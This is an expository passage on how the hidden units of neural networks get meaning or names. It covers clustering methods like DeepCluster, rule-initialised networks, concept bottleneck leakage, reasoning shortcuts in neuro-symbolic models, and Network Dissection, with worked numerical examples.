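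Grouping images by their raw pixels works poorly. When Le and colleagues tried it with k-means, a standard clustering method, the best of 30,000 clusters scored 68.5% on cats. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, grouped images by their hidden activations instead and used the groups to improve the network. Their method, DeepCluster, repeats three steps:

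1. Run every image $x_n$ through the network and record its activations $f(x_n)$ in a late layer.
2. Use k-means to sort the images into $k$ clusters. The method chooses cluster centres $\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_k$ and a cluster number $y_n$ for each image so as to make $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert f(x_n)-\mathbf{c}_{y_n}\rVert^2$ small.
3. Treat each image's cluster number as its label, and train the network to predict it with the same cross-entropy as an ordinary classifier.

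The method can start from random weights because even an untrained image network preserves some useful information. A classifier that used the activations of one such network reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would score 0.1%.

The network could make its clusters perfectly predictable by putting every image in the same one. To prevent this, whenever a cluster became empty, Caron and colleagues split another in two. They also drew training images equally from all the clusters so that large ones could not dominate.

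DeepCluster's output units have targets, but their categories can change from round to round. Output unit 17 might collect beaches in one round and terriers in the next. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) explains that k-means numbers its clusters in an arbitrary order each time, so the program has to reset the output layer after every round. Only the earlier layers keep what they have learned.

To compare two groupings $A$ and $B$ of the same images, Caron and colleagues used normalised mutual information:

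$$\mathrm{NMI}(A;B)=\frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

$H$ measures the uncertainty about an image's group, and $I$ measures how much knowing the image's group in $A$ reduces the uncertainty about its group in $B$. The result is 0 if the groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are the same apart from their names. Agreement between the clusters and ImageNet's labels rose during training, although the network never used those labels. But agreement between clusters from consecutive rounds levelled off below 0.8, so many images kept changing clusters.

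Some units in the last of the network's image-filtering layers responded to images of particular kinds of objects. Others responded to photographic style, and two of them seemed to respond to blurred backgrounds and depth of field, which a person listing categories for ImageNet would be unlikely to think of.

People still shaped the categories. The researchers removed colour from the images, so no cluster could depend on it. They trained the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies, which taught it to ignore position and left-right orientation. People had also chosen ImageNet's categories, each with roughly the same number of images. The researchers picked the number of clusters by testing the network on another dataset with human labels, where 10,000 clusters worked better than 1,000.

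SelfLabel, a later method, assumes that the clusters divide the data equally, according to *Unsupervised Image Classification for Deep Representation Learning* (2020). This prevents all the data from collapsing into one cluster, but if 90% of the photographs showed dogs and there were three clusters, the dogs would have to be spread over all three.

*Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) describes how later methods changed the clustering. SwAV updated its clusters continuously during training, while DINO used no explicit clusters and left the grouping to the network's last layers. The 2025 method returned to explicit clusters because keeping the clustering separate made training more stable and easier to inspect. Explicit clusters are also easier to name, since one can list their members.

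*DDCL* (2026) points out that k-means lies outside the gradient calculation, so the network's error cannot directly adjust the clusters, and proposes a method in which it can. Cluster quality also depends on the data. In tests for *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), clusters became less distinct when the images were corrupted, and when some classes were rare, the clusters often failed to keep them separate.

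### Clusters as symbols

In *How a neural net grows symbols* (1996), the mathematician James Franklin proposed that clustering could provide the symbols that networks seemed to lack. He argued that a trained network is like a thermometer, which tracks the present temperature but can't represent any other. To imagine a winged horse, a system needs separate symbols for wings and horses that it can recombine.

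Clustering turns continuous experience into separate items. It gives each group of similar experiences, such as those of cats, its own tag. The data determine what each tag covers, so its meaning does not depend entirely on a user's interpretation. Clusters can contain smaller clusters. If the cluster for cats lies inside the cluster for animals, the system has a basis for the statement "a cat is an animal".

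Franklin thought that networks could form their own categories, and pointed to a family of networks called ART. These networks compare each input with the existing clusters, and typically start a new cluster if none is similar enough. He reported that they had already sorted large collections of fingerprints and Chinese characters.

His proposal meets only half the requirements for a symbol. The tags are discrete and stand for something, but he left their use in rules as "the next task". Harnad found that networks lacked this rule-governed combination. Franklin's claim that a trained network is useless for any other task was also too strong. When Le and colleagues trained their network further to recognise 22,000 kinds of objects, it reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for one that started from random weights.

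Franklin wanted all experiences of cats to get one tag and all experiences of dogs another. Clustering algorithms don't guarantee this. He acknowledged that some require the number of clusters in advance, some tend to find clusters of a certain shape, and some give different results if the data arrive in a different order.

### Giving clusters human names

A clustering program returns numbers, so people have to find out which words fit. The usual method is to take images that already have labels, count how many of each class fall into each cluster, and give every cluster a different name so that as many images as possible match. If $n_{k,c}$ is the number of images of class $c$ in cluster $k$, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one assignment of names to clusters, the score is

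$$\text{accuracy}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_{k,\pi(k)}$$

Suppose a program sorts 50 cats, 50 dogs and 50 horses into three clusters:

| | Cats | Dogs | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

There are six ways to assign the names. Calling the clusters "cat", "dog" and "horse" in that order matches 45 + 5 + 50 = 100 images. Calling them "dog", "cat" and "horse" also matches 100. The other four assignments match 45 or 5. (With more clusters, a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all.)

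The best accuracy is therefore 100 out of 150, or 67%. "Horse" is an excellent name for cluster 3. Clusters 1 and 2 have to be named "dog" and "cat", but each contains equal numbers of both animals, so neither name fits. The two ways of assigning these names give the same accuracy, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Reporting only the 67% might suggest that the program had partly separated cats from dogs, when it had not separated them at all.

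Cluster 2 may still have a definite basis. Perhaps its ten animals were all photographed in snow. The matching can't reveal this, because "in snow" is not among the available names. It can't even show that cluster 2 is unnecessary for applying the three names. If the program had put all 100 cats and dogs into cluster 1 and left cluster 2 empty, the best assignment would still match 100 images.

Mutual information does distinguish these two results. Whether an animal is in cluster 1 or cluster 2 gives no information about whether it is a cat or a dog, so the extra division only adds uncertainty. The normalized mutual information between clusters and labels is 0.66 for the clusters in the table and 0.76 if clusters 1 and 2 are merged. But this measure compares whole groupings and doesn't provide a name for any cluster.

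One can also drop the one-to-one rule and name each cluster after its most common class. In the example, clusters 1 and 2 could then both be named "cat", which would again match 100 images but leave no cluster for dogs. This rule also favors using more clusters. If each of the 150 images had its own cluster, every name would be right even though the program had grouped nothing.

The one-to-one rule avoids that problem, but works badly when there are many more clusters than words. DeepCluster did best with 10,000 clusters on a dataset with 1,000 class names, so at least 9,000 clusters would get no name unless people looked through the images in them or used a program to describe them.

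## What happens when hidden neurons are named before training?

A designer who wants readable hidden units can name them before training instead of looking for names afterwards. The designer then has to tie each unit to its name, because an ordinary hidden unit gets corrections only from the layers after it. Designers have done this by copying starting weights from written rules, providing labels for each concept, and using fixed rules to turn the concepts into an answer.

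### Units that start out as rules

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) described KBANN, a program that translates if-then rules into a network and then trains it. The facts in the rules become input units and the final conclusion becomes an output unit. Each intermediate conclusion becomes a hidden unit and keeps its name.

*A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) gives a small example in which conclusion a follows from b and c, b follows from d, e and f, and c follows from f and g. The network therefore has hidden units for b and c. To make b active only when d, e and f are all active, KBANN puts large weights on those three connections and chooses the bias so that two active inputs are not enough. Weights of 4 and a bias of −10 would do this, because three active inputs give a total of 2 and two give −2.

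If two separate rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN first creates a new unit for each rule, because one weighted sum can't represent "B, C and D, or else D, E, F and G". It also connects all the units in neighbouring layers with weights of zero and adds a small random number to every weight. The network then gives the same answers as the rules, but training can strengthen connections that the rules left out.

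Towell and Shavlik's best-known test was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. According to rules from the biological literature, a promoter needs "contact" and "conformation", and contact needs the right sequences in two regions, "minus35" and "minus10". Each of these terms except "promoter" became a hidden unit. The training set had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The original rules were too strict and rejected all 106, so they classified only half correctly.

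Shavlik reports an experiment in which networks were repeatedly trained on 105 sequences and tested on the remaining one. KBANN made 4 errors in 106 tests, while a standard network with the same number of hidden units and random starting weights made 8. The rules were evidently a useful starting point, even though they had failed to recognise any promoters.

The training targets covered only the output "promoter", and nobody labelled sequences as having or lacking the right minus10 region. The name "minus10" was still more likely to describe its unit correctly after training than a name in a randomly initialised network, because the unit's starting weights already fitted the name.

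### Do the names survive training?

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) turned the trained network back into rules. Their method groups a unit's incoming weights by size, replaces each weight with its group's average, and removes groups that never affect whether the unit activates.

For example, suppose a unit activates when its total input is above 11. It has weights of about 6.1 from A, C and F and about 1.1 from B, D, E and G. If only one of A, C and F is active, the total is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5. If two are active, it is at least 12.2. The four small weights therefore never change the result, and the rule is "at least two of A, C and F".

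The extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the promoter training examples. This shows that the rules describe the network's behaviour well, but the names in them could still be wrong. The method copies each name from the original rule, on the assumption that training has not changed the unit's meaning much. Towell and Shavlik inspected trained networks and found the meanings "usually are quite stable", though they acknowledged earlier work by Richard Sutton suggesting that this might not hold in general.

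The promoter rules illustrate what "stable" means here. One original rule for minus10 required four particular bases (the chemical letters of DNA). The trained version adds 3.8 for each of those bases that is present and fires if the total exceeds 10, so three of the four are enough, totaling 11.4. But certain wrong bases subtract 3.0, and one of them in the remaining position lowers the total to 8.4, below the threshold. The unit still responds to the same region and mostly to the same bases, so "minus10" is still a fair name, though the category is looser.

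The name "conformation" worked less well, because the trained network did not use those units. Their incoming weights may still have matched the original rules, but anyone who used "conformation" to explain the network's answers would have been mistaken. The units' lack of influence probably reflected a real fact about DNA, because another program, which revised the rules directly without using a network, also dropped the conformation rules.

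Hidden units are more likely to lose their named meanings when the original rules lack a concept that the task needs. Towell and Shavlik found that training then modifies existing units to make up for the missing concept, often changing their meanings substantially. According to *Dynamically adding symbolically meaningful nodes to knowledge-based neural networks*, missing rules can cause training to corrupt even rules that were correct at the start. *TopGen*, an extension of KBANN, tries to prevent these changes by adding hidden units during training.

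Extra conditions in the rules did less harm than missing ones. Shavlik describes tests in which KBANN beat a standard network until the designers added about 50% more conditions. It lost its advantage when they removed about 25% of the conditions. Training can reduce an unnecessary weight to zero fairly easily, but the network needs a unit to represent a missing concept.

One way to protect the names is to change how weights decay. Hinton's family-tree network shrank every weight towards zero, which made its units easier to read. In a knowledge-based network, Shavlik recommends pulling each weight towards its starting value instead. A penalty of this kind is

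$$\lambda\sum_i (w_i-w_i^{0})^2$$

where $w_i^0$ is the starting weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. A large $\lambda$ preserves the meanings in the original rules, but it preserves their mistakes too. The promoter rules needed to change before they could recognise anything, so a designer can't simply make the pull as strong as possible.

### Concept units with labels

In concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, the named hidden units have their own training targets. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes these models as routing predictions through a layer of concepts that people can understand and change. A bird classifier might first estimate whether the bird is red and has a crest, then use only those estimates to choose a species.

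The first part of the model, $f$, turns an image $x$ into concept activations $\mathbf{c}=f(x)$. The second part, $h$, turns them into an answer. If $y_n$ is the label for the answer on image $n$ and $g_{n,j}$ is the label for concept $j$, a joint loss for training both parts is

$$L=\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(h(f(x_n)),y_n\big)+\lambda\sum_j \ell\big(f_j(x_n),g_{n,j}\big)\Big]$$

The function $\ell$ measures error, for instance by cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count. If $\lambda$ is zero, the concept units still have names, but the concept labels have no effect on training.

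Designers can also train the parts separately. In sequential training, they train $f$ on the concept labels and then train $h$ on the activations that $f$ produces. In independent training, they train $h$ on the concept labels instead, so $h$ first receives the activations of $f$ when someone uses the whole model.

The bottleneck lets a person correct a concept by hand. Suppose the score $s$ for "cardinal" is 4 × red + 2 × crest − 3, and the probability of a cardinal is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. In a badly lit photograph, the model gives "red" an activation of 0.2 and "crest" 0.9, so the score is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40. If a birdwatcher sees that the bird is red and sets the first activation to 1, the score rises to 2.8 and the probability to 0.94. An ordinary network has no comparable way for the birdwatcher to apply this knowledge.

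Concept labels tie units to their names much more reliably than starting weights do, although concept units, like output units, can learn annotators' regular mistakes. Concept units also have a problem that output units don't, because later parts of the network use their exact activations, and the joint loss adjusts those activations to improve the answer as well as to match the concept labels.

The gradient shows how the two influences combine. If a concept unit uses the same smooth curve and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is

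$$\lambda(c-g)+s_y$$

where $c$ is its activation, $g$ is its label and $s_y$ is the slope from the error in the answer. Training can settle where these terms cancel, at $c=g-s_y/\lambda$. If $g$ is 1 and $s_y$ is 0.1 at that point, the activation is 0.9 when $\lambda$ is 1, but only 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.2. The activation is then a compromise between the concept label and whatever would help the answer.

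### Leakage

A concept unit leaks when its activation carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named after. For example, a model might have to distinguish zebras from tigers, in equal numbers, using a single concept unit called "striped". Every image has the concept label 1, so a model that uses only the true concept can do no better than guess, which gives an average cross-entropy of $\log 2\approx 0.69$.

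Now suppose training gives zebras an activation of 0.95 and tigers 0.85. If people count anything above 0.5 as "striped", the concept accuracy is 100%. The second part of the model can also get every answer right by putting the boundary between the animals at 0.9, even though stripes can't distinguish the two.

The joint loss does little to prevent this. The departures from 1 add an average of only 0.107 to the concept error. With a large enough weight, the second part can reduce the answer error almost to zero, so leaking lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ is above about 6. If the activations were closer together, at 0.99 and 0.97, the concept error would be 0.020, and preventing the leak would take a $\lambda$ of about 34. If nothing limits the weights in the second part, no fixed value of $\lambda$ rules out leakage.

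Leakage can make it harmful to correct activations by hand. Someone who sees a "striped" activation of 0.85 for a tiger might reasonably set it to 1 to confirm the concept. But 1 is above the boundary at 0.9, so the model changes its correct answer, "tiger", to "zebra".

Sequential training doesn't fully prevent the problem. If the tiger photographs are darker and their stripes harder to see, $f$ may give them slightly lower activations, and $h$ can learn to use the difference. Independent training prevents this because $h$ is trained on the concept labels instead of $f$'s activations. Rounding every activation to 0 or 1 also removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. Either remedy would reduce the accuracy in this example from 100% to 50%.

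A designer can recover the lost accuracy by adding a concept such as "orange", which requires more labels, or by adding unnamed hidden units to carry the remaining information. The unnamed units make the named ones less likely to carry information beyond their concepts, but part of the answer then depends on units that nobody can interpret. Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem in a larger model either. A unit can still carry unintended information by making errors that follow a pattern, but these errors lower the concept accuracy, so people can see them.

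Concept accuracy alone can't measure leakage. A more direct measure compares how much the activations and the true concepts reveal about the answer:

$$\text{leakage}=I(\mathbf{c};y)-I(\mathbf{g};y)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information used earlier to compare clusters with labels. In the example, the activations identify the animal completely and the true concept provides no information about it, so the leakage is 1 bit. Leakage is harder to calculate for real models, because one has to estimate the information in many continuous activations at once. A unit that fails to detect its concept can offset leakage elsewhere, so one should look at concept errors alongside the difference.

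### When only the answer has a label

Labelling every concept in every image takes a lot of work, so neuro-symbolic models, which combine a network with explicit rules, are often trained without concept labels. The network estimates the concepts, a fixed rule turns those estimates into an answer, and the training data provide targets only for the answer. Because the rule is written in terms of named concepts, one might expect the units with those names to learn to represent them.

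*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption can fail. Symbol grounding is the problem of connecting symbols to what they stand for. In one example, a car must stop whenever its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A network that consistently swaps the two labels will still stop the car at exactly the right times.

The usual calculation shows what happens during training. For an image $x$, a probabilistic neuro-symbolic model adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that are consistent with an answer:

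$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\sum_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbb{1}\{(\mathbf{c},y)\text{ satisfies the rule}\}\,p(\mathbf{c}\mid x)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the combination and answer satisfy the rule and 0 otherwise. $Z_x$ makes the answer probabilities add up to 1.

If the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and the two are treated as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities also gives 0.92, so the training error is the same whether the image shows a red light or a pedestrian.

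Training can even strengthen a mistake. Suppose the image shows only a pedestrian and the correct answer is "stop". With independent sigmoid units, the push on a concept unit's score is

$$\frac{p(\text{go})}{p(\text{stop})}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is its current probability. The "red light" unit gets a push of 0.078 and the "pedestrian" unit gets 0.017, so training raises the wrong unit 4.5 times as strongly. Other images may counteract this, but the rule itself gives no reason to prefer the correct unit.

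Different neuro-symbolic methods have the same basic difficulty. Abductive learning, for example, finds the combination of concepts that is closest to the network's current prediction and consistent with the correct answer, then uses it as the training target. If the network labels the pedestrian "red light", that label already leads to the correct answer, "stop", so the method keeps it as the target. Takemura and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Yang and colleagues that a suitable measure of closeness reduces this risk.

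### A formal definition

Marconato and colleagues call this kind of failure a reasoning shortcut. Let $f^*(x)$ be the intended concept values for an input, $f(x)$ the network's values and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Suppose the concepts are clear from the input and every concept combination has one answer. The network fits the training data perfectly when

$$\beta(f(x))=\beta(f^*(x))$$

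for essentially every input that can occur in the data. It has a reasoning shortcut if this holds but $f(x)\neq f^*(x)$ for some of those inputs.

More examples of the same kind don't help. The proof holds even with unlimited, error-free data and a completely correct rule. If two concept combinations lead to the same answer, replacing one with the other wherever it occurs in a correct network leaves every answer unchanged.

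A sufficiently flexible network is certain to learn the right concepts only if each training answer is compatible with a single combination of concepts. But then you could work out all the concept labels from the answer anyway. Most useful rules give the same answer for several combinations, as with "stop", so some other restriction is needed to guarantee the right concepts.

A network that relies on a reasoning shortcut still gives accurate answers that comply with the rule. The shortcut may not matter to someone who only needs to know whether the car will stop in conditions like those in training, but it can cause problems when people use the concepts for something else. Marconato and colleagues imagine giving a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights to an ambulance whose rule allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would drive when there were pedestrians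 in the road.

The explanations would also be false. If the original system stopped for a pedestrian, it would report a red light as the reason. A formal proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" unit is active would not reliably show that it stops for pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues cite nine papers in which neuro-symbolic models developed shortcuts under standard conditions, but they add that it is hard to estimate how often this happens in real applications.

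### Inverting two bits

The smallest complete example uses two images, each showing the digit 0 or 1. The answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they are the same. A network reads each image, and a fixed rule combines its two readings. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the answers don't change:

| Actual digits | Answer | Network's readings | Answer from readings |
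|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Answer accuracy is 100% and concept accuracy is 0%. Even training data that includes every combination of digits may give no reason to prefer the correct reading.

If the same network reads each image separately, it can map the actual digits to its readings in four ways: copy them, invert them, always output 0, or always output 1. Only copying and inverting give correct answers, so inverting is the task's one shortcut.

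A network that reads both images together has more freedom. It can send the pair 0, 0 to either 0, 0 or 1, 1, and it has two choices for each of the other three pairs as well. That makes $2^4=16$ mappings with perfect answers, of which 15 are shortcuts. In general, the number of mappings that fit is

$$\prod_{\mathbf{g}}\big|\{\mathbf{c}:\beta(\mathbf{c})=\beta(\mathbf{g})\}\big|$$

where the product includes every combination $\mathbf{g}$ of true concepts that occurs in training. For the car's two concepts, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", giving $3^3\times 1=27$ mappings. Adding a "green light" concept that the rule never uses raises the number to $6^6\times 2^2=186{,}624$. (These totals count only mappings that send each true combination to one definite reading.)

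### Three digits and two sums

A task can have shortcuts even if its rule uses every concept. Suppose a network has to read handwritten digits, and the training data contain only the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If the network reads 2 as $a$, it must read 3 as $5-a$ and 4 as $6-a$. With the digits 0 to 9 available, $a$ can be anything from 0 to 5, so six mappings fit the data.

Takemura and colleagues use a version that includes 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 and allows only the digits 0 to 4. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. Three possibilities remain for the others:

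| Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | Reading of 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The second row maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3. It gets every training sum right but only two of the five digits, 0 and 1. The third row does no better. Adding 3 + 4 = 7 to the training data would rule out both shortcuts without labelling any digits. A designer who can choose the training questions may therefore be able to ensure, with little effort, that the neurons match their names.

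Both shortcuts also read two different digits as the same one. If a designer insists that every digit has its own reading, only the correct mapping remains. Takemura and colleagues normally impose this one-to-one condition. By their definition, the number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that fit all the constraints, minus the intended one. The digit task then has no shortcuts with the one-to-one condition and two without it, so a count is hard to interpret unless one knows which mappings it includes. (Their program can count either kind.)

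The one-to-one condition isn't always enough. In another of their examples, the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 appear only in the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. The images in each sum can be mapped to either pair of digits, in either order, which gives eight one-to-one mappings. The intended mapping gets all four digits right, two others get two right, and the remaining five get none right. If every mapping were equally likely, the average concept accuracy would be 25%, the same as guessing, even though all eight mappings give 100% answer accuracy.

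### Checking a task before training

People can look for shortcuts before training a network, because the rules and training answers are already available. Takemura and colleagues use a logic program to search for mappings from image groups to concept values, other than the intended one, that also fit the rules and answers. The method applies only if the constraints are explicit. It also assumes that the network groups the images consistently and can go wrong only by attaching the wrong concept values to the groups.

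One necessary condition is that exchanging two concept values must never turn one valid mapping into another. This is fairly easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the names are right. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each reading to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The readings 0, 1, 2 fit, as do 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Exchanging two values never turns any of these into another, yet the last two are shortcuts.

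The constraints in this example connect all the images, so a connected set of constraints isn't a guarantee either. The guarantee depends on whether some rearrangement of the concepts still satisfies every constraint. In the earlier example with two sums, the rearrangement exchanged pairs, while here it rotates all three digits.

A single alternative mapping proves that a task has shortcuts, but proving that it has none may require searching a huge number of possibilities. Takemura and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them are also hard. Their repair program instead adds constraints step by step. It needs at most as many steps as there are shortcuts, which is a useful limit for a task with three shortcuts but a weak one for a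 task with 186,623.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the example with 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, telling the network that one image shows a 1 also determines the image of 2. Two one-to-one mappings remain, because the network may still exchange 0 and 3. One more label settles those. (Takemura and colleagues say that the first label reduces the eight mappings to four, but four is the number left from the 16 mappings that allow two images to have the same reading.)

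If each new label eliminates half of the remaining mappings, ten labels are enough to choose among 1,024. In the worst case, people have to label every concept whose reading is uncertain. These counts treat each kind of image, such as "a handwritten 1", as needing one label, but a real network may need many labelled examples of a kind before it treats all images of that kind alike.

The network's structure also affects how many labels are needed. In the exclusive-or task, one labelled digit rules out inversion if the network processes each image separately in the same way. If the network processes both images together, it can get each of the four pairs wrong independently, so every pair needs a label. Separate processing therefore helps when the concepts belong to separate parts of the input. It is harder to arrange when they appear in the same photograph, as a pedestrian and a traffic light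 might.

Another remedy is to train the same concept units on several tasks. Suppose the car also learns the ambulance rule, under which only a pedestrian makes it stop in an emergency. An image with a red light and no pedestrian now leads to "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, while an image with a pedestrian leads to "stop" in both cases. This reduces the number of mappings that fit from 27 to 4. The two tasks still don't determine whether a red light is also present when there is a pedestrian, since this never changes either answer. The extra task needs its own rule and labelled answers, and it helps only if it separates concepts that the first task confused.

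Reconstruction requires the network to recreate the input from its concept units. If it reads 2 and 4 both as 3, it can't tell which digit to draw. Ideally, then, reconstruction removes mappings that merge different concepts, but leaves those that only rearrange them:

| Task | Mappings that fit the answers | Mappings that also keep concepts distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, digits read separately | 2 | 2 |
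| Exclusive-or, digits read together | 16 | 4 |
| Digits 0 to 4 with four training sums | 3 | 1 |
| Digits 0 to 3 with two training sums | 16 | 8 |
| Car stops for a pedestrian or red light | 27 | 6 |

Each number includes the intended mapping. Reconstruction completely solves the third task but does not address inversion in the first. It also requires a second network to recreate the image, and real photographs contain much more than the named concepts. If the designer adds unnamed units for the background, those units may also carry information about the concepts, which makes reconstruction less effective.

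Uncertainty estimates can show that more than one mapping fits the answers, although they can't identify the right one. One way to get them is to train several networks that fit the answers and compare their concepts. If half of the networks invert the digits in the exclusive-or task, the average activation for each digit will be 0.5, even though they all give the same answers. This method requires training several networks, and it won't reveal the ambiguity if they all learn the same shortcut.

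The uncertainty has to cover combinations of concepts. For the digits 0 and 1, the networks might be equally divided between the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both give the correct answer. A model that treats the two digits as independent can only record that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It must then give half the total probability to the impossible readings (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its answer is a guess. It can only give a confident answer by choosing one reading, which may be the inverted one. Takemura and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by van Krieken and colleagues that identifies this independence assumption as an obstacle to recognising shortcuts.

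Marconato and colleagues conclude that no remedy yet produces reliable concepts with little annotation. Uncertainty estimates can at least help people choose which few images to label. If the networks disagree only about which digit is 0, a person needs to label some zeros but no other images.

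## How are hidden neurons named after training?

Designers leave most hidden units without a concept, so people can only name these units by studying what they do after training. Hinton did this by hand for the six units that coded people in his family-tree network. Current networks have far too many units for that, and researchers have written programs to do most of the work. Most of the programs follow roughly the same four steps:

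1. Run a large set of inputs (the probing set) through the finished network and record the unit's activation for each one.
2. Collect the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
3. Propose a name that fits those inputs.
4. Score how well the name matches the activations.

Suppose a unit has activations of 9, 8 and 7 for three photographs of dogs on grass, and 0 for photographs of a cat on a sofa and a car in a street. "Dog" and "grass" both fit perfectly. A photograph of a dog on a sofa would help to decide between them. But if the program's list of names includes "dog" and not "grass", it will choose "dog" with a perfect score on the original five photographs, even if the unit responds only to grass. The name depends on the probing set and the list of names as well as on the unit.

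### Comparing regions of an image

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named units in the convolutional layers of image networks. These layers repeat the same small calculation at every position in the image, so each unit (strictly, each channel) produces a coarse map of its activations across the image instead of a single number.

The possible names came from Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked where each concept appears, mostly pixel by pixel. The researchers tested each unit against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

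For each unit $k$, the program finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel that reaches the threshold. It then compares this mask, $M_k(x)$, with the mask $L_c(x)$ for a concept $c$, using a score called intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

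The top line is the number of pixels in both masks, and the bottom line is the number in at least one. Suppose a unit is active at 200 pixels, dogs cover 300, and 120 pixels are in both masks. The union is 200 + 300 − 120 = 380 pixels, so the score is 120/380, or 0.32. The program repeats the calculation for every concept and names the unit after the one with the highest score, provided that score is above 0.04.

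That threshold is low. With masks of the same size, 20 shared pixels would be enough, because 20/480 is just over 0.04. The unit would be named "dog" even though 90% of its active pixels were elsewhere. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units meet even this threshold, including in the network that Bau and colleagues found most interpretable.

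Part of the reason is arithmetic, however. Since the threshold lets through only 0.5% of positions, a concept that covers 10% of all pixels can score at most about 0.05, even if every active pixel lies inside it. A concept that covers more than about 12.5% can't become a name. A low score may mean that the unit is unrelated to the concept, or just that the concept covers a large area.

Bau and colleagues also showed raters 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and asked whether the unit's proposed name described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises places, raters accepted 71% of the program's names and 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the program's names and 82% of the human ones.

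These percentages leave out units that the raters couldn't agree on. If none of those units had a good name, the program succeeded with about 54% of all units in the last layer and 22% in the first.

The first layer did worse because it responds to simple patterns of colour and texture, and Broden has few names for them. In a middle layer, one unit a person had described as "horizontal lines" was named "crosswalk", probably the closest match available. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will not score well if its concept is missing from Broden. A low score could therefore mean either that the unit has no clear category or that its category is not in Broden.

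### Names with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, created more possible names by combining Broden's concepts. In the example above, 80 of the unit's active pixels were not on dogs. Suppose 50 of those 80 are on cats, and cats cover 60 pixels. "Dog OR cat" then shares 170 pixels with the unit, and the union is 390 pixels, so the score rises from 0.32 to 0.44.

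The researchers used 1,105 concepts, which give over a billion ordered sets of three, even before counting the choices of AND, OR and NOT. Their program could not try them all, so it used beam search. It kept the ten best names it had found, extended each with one more concept, kept the ten best results, and repeated this up to a chosen length. Beam search can miss the best name if that name's parts score badly on their own. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search that is certain to find it.

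In a network that recognises places, the average score for 512 units rose from 0.059 when each name used one concept to 0.099 when it could combine up to ten. For example, the best single-concept name for unit 106 was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A longer name that included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields scored 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the nearest single concept.

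The best score can't fall as names get longer, because the program can always keep the short name. So a higher score is weak evidence that the longer name describes one idea. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the images had something in common but the words did not. For example, the program named one unit "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". People looking at the images could see that the unit responded to vertical rails, which Broden doesn't include. The formula would be a poor guide to new images, since it leaves out balcony railings and includes every part of a bus.

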